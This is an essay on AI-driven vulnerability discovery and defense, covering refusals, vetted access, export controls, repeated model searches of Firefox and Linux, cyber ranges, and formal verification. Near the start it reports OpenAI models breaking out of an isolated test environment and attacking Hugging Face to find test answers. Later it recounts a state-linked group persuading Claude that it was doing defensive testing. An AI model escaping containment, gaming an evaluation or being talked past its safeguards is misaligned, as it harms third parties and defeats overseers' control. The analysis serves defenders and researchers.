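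The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, so no stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Five days after the company's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, in a supposedly isolated environment. The models broke out to look for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

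Access was therefore unequal in two ways. The attacking side included a model no customer could get, and it ran without the restrictions Hugging Face faced. The defenders used a model that scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on the government test of attack skills that Mosk cites. They still contained the intrusion, so a weaker model can be good enough for some defensive work. Reading an attacker's records after the fact is probably easier than finding unknown flaws.

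In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He sees open models as the fastest way to give all defenders what attackers already have. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models, and his company's report is more cautious, saying the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to test a capable model and have it running on their own machines before they need it.

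That advice suits a company that works with AI models every day. To prepare for an attack that may never happen, a small firm would have to buy or rent the hardware, choose a model and learn to use it.

### Vetted users and excluded countries

AI companies try to solve the problem of refusals by checking who their users are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the break-in and urged other defenders to apply. A weakness of such programs is that an organization has to see the need for access and get approval before an attack, and those with the least security staff are the least likely to do so.

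Safeguards can also stop honest users while letting dishonest ones through. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to spy on about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group convinced the model that the group was doing defensive testing, then had the model carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Yet the safeguards blocked Hugging Face's team from doing actual defensive work.

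When vetting works as intended, it gives defenders a head start rather than equal access. The National Academies expect controlled access and export controls to gain time, but doubt these measures can last while the technology spreads so quickly around the world.

Governments can cut off access altogether. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards limiting the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses that relied on them had to stop in the middle of tasks. On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and on July 1, Anthropic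 restored international access to Fable with stricter safeguards.

The order was meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but it also temporarily cut defenders off from the models, including defenders in the United States and allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski compare countries without their own frontier AI to trailing-edge organizations. Such a country may face an enemy that has a frontier model while a foreign government decides whether the country's defenders can use one. China could put similar limits on its companies' future models. Anthropic has already excluded Chinese firms from its products, and therefore from Project Glasswing.

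Open-weight models are the obvious backup because no government can turn off a downloaded copy, but they can be much weaker than closed models. In July 2026, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to exploit 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had those models' full abilities either.

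Defenders excluded from frontier AI are not always behind their attackers. If a criminal group and its victim are both limited to Kimi K3, they have equal access to a weaker model. The danger is greatest when the attacker is a state with its own frontier AI, or someone who has bypassed the safeguards on the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful break-ins still depend on basic mistakes, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so for many countries the loss of frontier AI is a growing risk more than an immediate one.

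### Which defenders?

The argument about resources is strongest when the defender makes a widely used program. Such a defender can spread the cost of searching for vulnerabilities across all its users, usually has security staff, and is likely to be approved by AI companies for access to their best models. A bank or a cloud company can also spend heavily, but it must spend part of its money on software and settings that nobody else shares. For a small manufacturer or a town government, premises 1 and 4 may both fail, even if the world as a whole spends far more on defense than on attack.

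Smaller organizations could replace their own systems with services run by a large provider that is better able to defend them. They would share the cost of searching for flaws, and the provider could install fixes for all of them at once. However, Lohn warns that relying on a few AI providers could make many systems fail in the same way, and that systems which gather too much information or control become valuable targets. An attacker who broke into the provider could reach thousands of its customers.

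Leaving the weakest defenders without help also puts everyone else at risk. Maschmeyer expects attackers to turn to small and medium-sized businesses and to countries with weaker defenses. He notes that attackers can use poorly defended allies of the United States as a base for operations against it, which gives even the richest defenders a reason to pay for other people's security.

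## Do stronger models reopen software already searched?

The plateau objection to premise 5 is that each stronger model may find vulnerabilities in software that defenders thought they had secured, even if they had money, staff and the best model available at the time. In 2026, several organizations searched the same software with successive models, which provides some evidence of how much the earlier searches missed.

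### What would count as reopening

A clear case of reopening meets four conditions:

- The stronger model searches the same code as the earlier one.
- Somebody made a real effort to search that code with the earlier model.
- Defenders fixed what the earlier search found.
- An attacker could do real damage with the new finds.

If the code has changed, the changes may have introduced the new flaws, and the older model might have found them just as easily. If defenders never finished their repairs, the stronger model may only be finding known flaws that they left unfixed. Bad repairs, like those Mierczuk and colleagues found, cause a similar problem, because flaws in them show that the patching was poor, not that the earlier search was incomplete.

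Budget is harder to rule out, because a model's success on any one run depends partly on luck. Suppose an older model finds a certain flaw once in 5,000 runs, at $50 a run. A defender who pays $50,000 for 1,000 runs has only an 18 percent chance of finding it. If a newer model finds the flaw once in 100 runs, the same budget makes success almost certain. But spending $750,000 on the older model would have given the defender a 95 percent chance, so the newer model's success wouldn't show that the older one was incapable of finding the flaw.

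Both kinds of flaw are a danger when the newer model comes out, because attackers can then find them cheaply. Before then, a rich defender can run the older model for longer to find the flaws it finds only rarely, but no amount of money helps with flaws it can't find at all.

Extra runs may also be wasted if the older model keeps searching in the wrong way. People have reviewed the compression library zlib so often that little is left to find by reading its code. When Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber search zlib without telling it what method to use, the model chose to build tools to test the running program rather than use its budget on reading. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code anyway.

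A whole generation of searches can also easily overlook missing permission checks and other logic errors, because these rarely cause a crash that an automated tool could detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such errors, and the simplest worked best. A codebase that has passed a search for crashes may therefore still have many logic errors, and finding them may depend more on changing what the search looks for than on using a stronger model.

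Weaker models can sometimes find flaws that a stronger model found first. John McIntosh, a security researcher, used frontier models to find two complex zero-days in Windows, one of them in 76 minutes with some human help. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) describes how he then tried the same search with open-weight models on his own machines. A GLM model succeeded unaided, and most of the others succeeded after a nudge. A nudge from someone who already knows the answer may reveal much of it, so only the GLM result is good evidence that weaker models could already have found the flaw.

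A later model may also find flaws that an earlier one missed because it is different, even if it is no stronger, as Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison of models suggests. This seems to have happened in practice with OpenBSD. After Anthropic had searched it with Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model of roughly the same generation, found a 23-year-old flaw in its kernel that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. But this provides little evidence about what stronger models do, since GPT-5.5-Cyber was not clearly the stronger of the two.

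### Firefox: 22, 271 and 81 flaws

Firefox has the longest public record of repeated AI searches.

| Model | What it found in Firefox | When the results became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 security-sensitive bugs, fixed in Firefox 148 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 271 vulnerabilities, fixed in Firefox 150 | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity | November 2026 |

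The rise from 22 to 271 fits the definition of reopening fairly well. The two sets of fixes are only two releases apart, so most of the 271 flaws were probably already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it. Mozilla had fixed the 22 flaws from that search. It wrote that a single one of the new flaws would have been a "red-alert" in 2025.

But the two searches may have differed in more than the model. Mozilla's team had been working on AI-assisted searches around the clock since February and had presumably become better at them. Mozilla's announcement does not compare the effort or money spent on each search. Some of the twelvefold increase could come from searching harder or in more places.

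Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April. That figure measures repair work and can't be compared with the number of flaws any one model found.

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI adapted for security work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), citing OpenAI's results, reports that the model produced evidence and repeatable tests for each of the 81 Firefox flaws and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

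Mozilla said in April that it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. That may well be true despite GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds, because a model that can find every kind of flaw can still miss many individual flaws. Suppose all 271 of the April flaws were serious and made up three quarters of the browser's serious flaws, in line with Chauvin's guess about how thorough such searches were. About 90 would have been left. The 81 finds therefore don't require any new kind of ability, and they don't contradict Mozilla's belief that the number of defects is finite.

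It is less clear how many of the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found because it is a stronger model. Firefox's programmers kept changing the code in the half year or so between the two searches, so some of the flaws may not have existed during the first. GPT-6 Cyber also comes from a different company than Mythos Preview and may have found some flaws because it searches differently. In October, Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with the open-weight model GLM 5.3 also relied on an unpublished flaw. GLM 5.3's predecessor had scored far below Mythos Preview on the US government's test of attack skills, so finding a new flaw in Firefox may not require a stronger model.

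The drop from 271 to 81 doesn't show that Firefox is running out of flaws, either. The 81 include only flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, but Mozilla announced the 271 without a breakdown by severity. It's also unclear whether the two searches were equally thorough. To show a decline, Mozilla would need to count flaws of the same severity, found with the same effort, in code of the same age.

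GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known flaws were more severe than people had thought. Defenders with long lists of flaws fix the dangerous ones first and may leave a minor one for months. If a stronger model can turn that minor flaw into a serious attack, they fixed the flaws in the wrong order, even if the model finds no new ones. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem when they tested Microsoft's ratings of Windows flaws.

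### The Linux kernel: the closest comparison

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs and users from interfering with one another. The Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers and on many phones and household devices. By the autumn of 2026, several models had already searched it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for it in the spring, and in June, OpenAI said its models had found critical flaws in it and written patches for them.

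OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes an automated system for searching the kernel for security flaws. Some agents look for promising code and others analyze it. Later stages check whether each suspected flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. The search concentrated on *local privilege escalation*, in which someone with limited access to a machine becomes its administrator. An attacker needs some access to the machine before using such a flaw, but many serious attacks include privilege escalation.

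OpenAI ran the system in October with the model it released the next day as GPT-6 Cyber. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the system analyzed | 2,308 |
| Flaws it reproduced on isolated test machines | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave administrator access | 1,169 |
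| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The system reproduced three quarters of the possible flaws, a big improvement on the worthless AI reports maintainers had complained about a year earlier. It developed working exploits for more than half of the flaws it reproduced. The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on. The system also demonstrated 291 information leaks, which don't give an attacker control by themselves.

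#### How much of the increase came from the model?

OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it used the same *research harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The Linux comparison is better than the Firefox one because the company and the harness stayed the same.

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, GPT-6 Cyber |
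|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of the run | $513,690 | About $1.21 million |
| Cost per exploited flaw | About $3,095 | $1,279 |

GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its run cost about 2.4 times as much. At $3,095 per flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol would have exploited about 391 flaws for the same $1.21 million, 557 fewer than GPT-6 Cyber. That estimate is probably too high, since a search usually finds the easy flaws first and the later ones cost more.

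At least 782 of the 948 flaws are ones that the July run did not exploit, so unfinished repairs can't explain the increase. At most 166 can be flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found in July and the kernel's maintainers had not yet fixed.

New code is a less likely explanation here than for Firefox, because the runs were only three months apart. It could explain the extra 557 flaws only if the kernel's programmers had added more than three times as many exploitable flaws in those months as GPT-5.6 Sol found in July in all the code it searched. The programmers were also fixing flaws, which left fewer for the October run to find.

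The two runs therefore give good evidence that a stronger model finds hundreds of serious flaws that a weaker one misses at the same price. OpenAI draws the same conclusion in its report, under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". But the runs can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to find those flaws or would have found them for, say, $10 million. A defender with that much to spend might have been able to fix many of them before GPT-6 Cyber existed.

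A smaller improvement in skill can produce a large jump in results. On ExploitGym, a test where the model is given the flaw to exploit, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5 percent of the time, only about half again as often as GPT-5.6 Cyber, the security version of the previous model, which succeeded 32.1 percent of the time. But finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw are separate steps, and improvements at each step multiply. A model that is a third better at each of the three steps produces about 2.4 times as many exploits, roughly the difference that remains between the two Linux runs after allowing for cost.

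#### What happened to the 948 flaws

The system proposed a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but people still had to review the patches. OpenAI sent the maintainers hundreds of reports with proposed patches, starting with the most critical, and planned to deal with the rest through Patch the Planet. By the end of the ten days of searching and analysis, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, suggests that the repairs were done.

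Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. Radar Digital notes that these numbers partly reflect work that Linux developers had done independently. Some of the flaws would therefore have been found without OpenAI, and this kind of overlap between searches helps defenders. But at least 545 of the 948 had no fix, no patch in preparation and no public discussion. Public discussion of a flaw before a fix exists also gives attackers a hint.

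All these results come from OpenAI, which sells the model. But maintainers can check each flaw themselves, and the fixes they had accepted by November provide some independent confirmation.

The total number of recorded kernel flaws is a poor guide to whether stronger models are finding serious flaws in Linux that earlier searches missed. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent versions and that the count could pass 2,000 with Linux 7.3, but the great majority are low priority or sit in obsolete drivers and features that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI's 948 are more serious because each has a working exploit. The many minor reports have also done some good by prompting maintainers to delete a batch of old drivers, along with any undiscovered flaws in them.

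### Other software on the same day

Tests that give two models the same targets avoid the problem of new code. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges in which a model must carry out a specific attack on software or hardware that people currently use, with no flaws planted for it to find. Some require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one that works in a realistic setup.

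In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 on the same version of the test.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database system, let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Irregular reproduced this flaw in several release lines of the database, including the latest, so it was not confined to the newest update, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same chance to find it.

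Another flaw was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's outer layer of protection for the test, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. A third let an app on a modern phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read.

Successful runs also cost much less with GPT-6 Astra, assuming the same price per token for both models, so a larger budget is unlikely to fully explain the difference between them. But the test doesn't meet every condition for reopening, because nobody repaired the products between the two models' attempts. It shows what a defender would have missed by relying on the older model at about that level of effort.

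Not every new model makes such a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol turned up, and concluded that the earlier generation already had this ability. A defender who had searched thoroughly with GPT-5.5 might have been only slightly more exposed after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, but much more exposed after GPT-6 Astra did.

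Neither model solved an Elite challenge, the category with the best-protected targets, and Irregular says GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone responsible for such a system, but GPT-5.6 Sol also failed at most of the Easy and Hard challenges that GPT-6 Astra later solved.

### Whole networks

A company's network can also look secure until a stronger model attacks it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and carry it out over many steps without help.

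In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates a small company with weak defenses. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI left a route for models to find. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

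The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It took five months to design, build and secure. This time nobody planted a route, so the models had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about.

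The results appear in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and in press accounts of its technical report.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

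A fault in the test equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models matters more to whether stronger models reopen searched software than the progress from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, because those are different networks. If a company had used GPT-5.6 Sol to test a network like Zero Energy in the summer, the model would have failed to get in, and the company might have concluded that the network could withstand AI attackers. A few months later, attackers with GPT-6 Astra would have got in every time, even though the network had not changed.

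Budget may also explain some of this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token allowance or different instructions. But the institute also saw the Astra models work in a new way on its ranges, treating the network as an open research problem, testing their own ideas and building tools for the purpose. If GPT-5.6 Sol can't work that way, a larger budget would have given it only limited help.

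Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company's network:

- The institute turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not apply to the versions that ordinary customers use.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watched it or responded to the attack.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began much as an attacker does who already has a foothold.
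- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users.

A small network takes less time to explore, but it gives an attacker fewer ways in. The models also had no employees to trick and no internet access. The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The lack of a security team is the biggest gap, because detecting intruders is one of the main advantages defenders have inside their own networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, and a team that noticed it early could have shut it out. Irregular's results suggest that newer models may be no better at evading detection than older ones. In Irregular's short evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although GPT-6 Astra did far better at long, multistage attacks. The new models may therefore have done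 less to weaken defenses that rely on finding intruders quickly than defenses that rely on having no way in.

The institute plans to separate the two parts of the problem in the next version of the range by starting some attempts outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

### How far the cases establish reopening

None of the cases meets all four conditions beyond dispute.

| Case | Same system? | Earlier AI search? | Earlier finds fixed? | Serious new finds? |
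|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, April | Two releases later | Yes, of unknown thoroughness | Yes | Yes, though severity varied or is unclear |
| Firefox, November | About half a year later | Yes | Yes | 81 rated high severity |
| Linux kernel | Three months later | Yes, with the same harness | Not known how many | At least 782 |
| FrontierCyber | Yes | Yes | No repairs between tests | Several zero-days |
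| Zero Energy | Yes | Yes, but it found no way in | Nothing to fix | Control of the network |

The cases have different gaps, however, so they are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. New code can't explain the results on FrontierCyber or Zero Energy, leftover flaws can't explain the Linux results, and a switch to another company's model can't explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. Anyone who doubts that stronger models find serious flaws missed in searches with weaker models would need a different explanation for each case.

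The evidence is weaker on whether the older models could have found those flaws with a larger budget. The Linux figures account for a budget about 2.4 times as large, but not twenty times as large. Nobody seems to have run an older model on a major program until it stopped finding flaws, fixed them all, and then tried a stronger model on the same code. That experiment would show whether defenders can get ahead of the next model by searching longer with the current one. It would be expensive, but OpenAI's July run on Linux cost about half a million dollars, which a large software company could afford.

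An easier check could determine how much of the effect comes from new code. Firefox and Linux have public histories that record when each line was added, so anyone can look up how old the flaws were once the fixes are public. If most of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 Firefox flaws are older than April, Mythos Preview could have found them but didn't.

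## Can flaws run out, or be ruled out by proof?

A stronger model can make a program vulnerable to attack again only if the program still contains serious flaws. Bobby Holley of Mozilla expects Firefox to run out of them. He writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. If he is right, premise 5 holds for Firefox no matter how good AI becomes.

### Why Firefox's flaws might run out

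Part of Holley's claim is trivially true, because Firefox has a finite amount of code and therefore a finite number of defects. That alone is little reassurance, since the total could be 100,000. His claim also requires that models can find every defect. Holley argues that they can because Mozilla designs Firefox in modules, so that people can reason about whether the code is correct. He writes that the program is complex but "not arbitrarily complex". If people can understand every part, a person could recognize any flaw, and so could a model that reasons about code as well as the best people do.

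He adds that Mozilla hasn't seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any flaw looks findable once somebody has explained it. For example, the OpenBSD flaw is easy to follow in hindsight, but people overlooked it for 27 years.

Flaws can also arise from interactions between modules. A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Good design makes most of these combinations irrelevant, but checking each module separately can still miss a flaw that depends on how three of them behave together. A stronger model could therefore find new flaws in Firefox, even if weaker models had stopped finding any, by linking familiar kinds of mistakes into longer chains.

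Holley's caveat is that as AI writes more code, the code may become too complicated for people to understand, and its flaws may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. He considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems. His argument therefore applies to the Firefox that people designed, and will apply to future versions only if Mozilla keeps them understandable.

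### Sparse or dense

Security experts were arguing about the number of flaws long before AI could look for them. In a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic*, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, because the answer affects whether intelligence agencies should report the flaws they find or keep them for spying. Dan Geer, then security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, took up the question at the Black Hat conference that summer. He said that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand.

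Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. It could offer ten times any competing bid and publish what it bought, which would leave other buyers with nothing. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, so American and Chinese agencies would mostly find different ones, and fixing a few would hardly slow anyone down. He made an exception for tools and coding practices that remove whole classes of flaws.

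In his 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla examined how often people reported flaws in several operating systems as those systems aged. If flaws were running out, reports should have become rarer, but he found little evidence that they did.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a different result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of whether software spoils or improves with age. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, beginning in 1998, and used the project's public history to work out which of 15 successive versions had introduced each one. This let them track flaws in the code already present in the oldest version, without counting those introduced by later changes.

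Of the 140 flaws, 62 percent were already in that oldest version. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer during the study, as would be expected if the stock were shrinking. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. About 61 percent of the code in the newest version had survived unchanged from the oldest. The flaws were therefore divided between old and new code roughly in proportion to the amount of each, although people had had less time to search the new code.

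The study is good evidence that repeated repair can make a fixed body of code safer, at least in a project as careful as OpenBSD. But it can't show that the code was close to running out of flaws, since fewer reports may mean that the remaining flaws are harder to find. The flaw that Mythos Preview later found in OpenBSD was in the code for nearly the whole study period, and nobody reported it.

Finding Geer's six thousand flaws one at a time, as people do, is hopeless, but AI models that can find most of them in a few searches make the task feasible. Repair is therefore no longer pointless when flaws are dense, provided that programmers don't replace the old flaws with new ones.

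### New code brings new flaws

Suppose programmers add *I* flaws to a product each month, and defenders remove a share *r* of the flaws present at the start of the month. If a month starts with *S* flaws, defenders remove *r* × *S* of them, so the number of flaws falls only if *r* × *S* is greater than *I*. As the number falls, defenders remove fewer flaws each month, until they remove only as many as programmers add. The number then settles at *I*/*r*.

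| Flaws added each month | Share removed each month | Number at which the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 80 | 50% | 160 |
| 80, but defenders catch 90% before release | 50% | 16 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but with any numbers, the formula leaves out how many flaws the program started with. Starting with 10,000 old flaws instead of 1,000 affects how long the cleanup takes, but after that the number remaining depends only on inflow and removal. So even if Holley is right that Firefox's present defects are finite, Firefox might never be free of flaws.

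Removing flaws faster after release also has a limit. Even if defenders found every flaw within a month, users would always be running software with flaws added in the latest month. Searching before release does better because it reduces the number of new flaws that are released, as in the last row.

Software may be hard to attack even if its flaws never run out. If defenders remove half the flaws every month, the average flaw survives about two months instead of the years that Ozment and Schechter measured. An attacker who needs half a year to find a flaw and build an exploit would usually be too late, but one who needs two days would usually have enough time. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox took two days or less.

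AI raises *r* by finding flaws faster, but it also raises *I* if programmers use it to write more code without making that code safer. If AI triples the amount of new code, the number of flaws per line has to fall by two thirds to keep the inflow constant.

#### Is AI-written code safe?

Tests from 2025 found many flaws in AI-written code. The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had a secure solution and an insecure one, and the models chose the insecure one 45 percent of the time. Newer and larger models wrote more reliable code, but it was not notably safer. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had models write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results with real exploits. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked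 correctly.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add 200 features to real open-source projects. One agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of the features, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5 percent of all 200 features.

These figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had originally built with a vulnerability, so the human score on the same tasks would have been close to zero. Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, also picked tasks where a known mistake was easy to make. The models tested were also all well behind those of late 2026, but some of the AI-written patches that Mierczuk and colleagues graded in August 2026 still introduced new flaws.

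The tests mostly measured code as the model first wrote it. A company can have another model search that code before release, and models in 2026 are much better at finding flaws than the tested models were. But next year's model may still find flaws that this search missed.

### What a proof can exclude

*Formal verification* replaces the search for flaws with a mathematical proof that a certain kind of flaw does not exist. Somebody first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program may do. A person or model then proves that, for every possible input and state, the program does only what the specification allows. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

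A proof covers every input, including those that tests miss. Hardly any ordinary test would try the acknowledgement that crashes OpenBSD, but anyone trying to prove that the code never writes to an invalid address would have got stuck on that case, because the statement was false there.

A true theorem about a system's security holds for every input anyone could send, including inputs that only a future AI would think of, so a stronger model can't break it. Premise 5 therefore holds for whatever the theorem covers, however far AI advances. A stronger model would have to attack the theorem's assumptions instead.

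The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they had proved its C code correct. The proof rules out many of the most common ways to break into a kernel, such as writing past the end of a piece of memory. The US military research agency DARPA later sponsored a test on an unmanned Boeing helicopter that used seL4. Professional hackers who started with access to one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls.

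#### How attackers get around a proof

seL4's proof took for granted that the hardware works as documented. It also initially assumed that the compiler, which turns the C code into machine instructions, makes no mistakes, and that the code that starts the kernel and some parts in assembly language are correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Even a kernel with perfect code could leak secrets, because the processor did not behave as assumed in the proof.

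The specification can also be wrong. If it allows every employee to read the payroll, a program that shows every employee the payroll is provably correct. Earlier searches for crashes did not find missing permission checks, and a proof could also fail to reveal them if the person who wrote the specification forgot to require the checks.

Finally, a verified kernel such as seL4 normally runs unverified programs. It can isolate a hijacked mail program from the rest of the machine, but it can't stop the intruder from reading the mail.

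#### What proofs cost

seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. The original proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 years of work, counting the time of everyone involved. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, which is less than Linux has, would take about 69,000 years of work. For most software, nobody seriously considered it.

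AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects bad ones automatically. A model can fail many times without anyone having to read the failed attempts, whereas a person has to judge each AI-written patch. In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted for this reason that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary use and that writing the specification would become the hard part.

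According to Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, his colleague Kim Morrison had by early 2026 used Claude, a general-purpose model, to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version came with a machine-checked proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Such work used to need proof specialists.

In the same example, a theorem about compressing and then decompressing data doesn't cover a malicious file that no compressor produced. That spring, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent run many test inputs through the new library. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's supporting software, which the program runs on, and a way to crash an unverified part of the library that reads archive files.

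Deciding exactly what a large program should do remains hard even when proofs become easier to produce. A compression library has one obvious job, while a browser has thousands, many of which nobody has specified exactly. Proof can therefore protect small, critical components sooner than it can protect all of Firefox. Programmers also have to repair the proofs with every release because the code keeps changing. AI helps with these repairs too, and new code that comes with a valid proof adds none of the flaws that the proof rules out.

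### Memory-safe languages

Most programmers get a limited version of this guarantee from the language they write in. C and C++ let a program write to memory it shouldn't, and such mistakes long accounted for about 70 percent of the serious flaws in Chrome. Rust prevents them. Its compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, and checks made while the program runs stop the remaining errors.

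This takes far less work than verification, because programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof. It also rules out far fewer kinds of flaws. A Rust program can still fail to check a user's password. One of those built-in checks may also halt the program, so an attacker who could have taken over a C program can still crash the Rust one. Programmers can also switch the protection off for parts of the code, which then need the same scrutiny as C.

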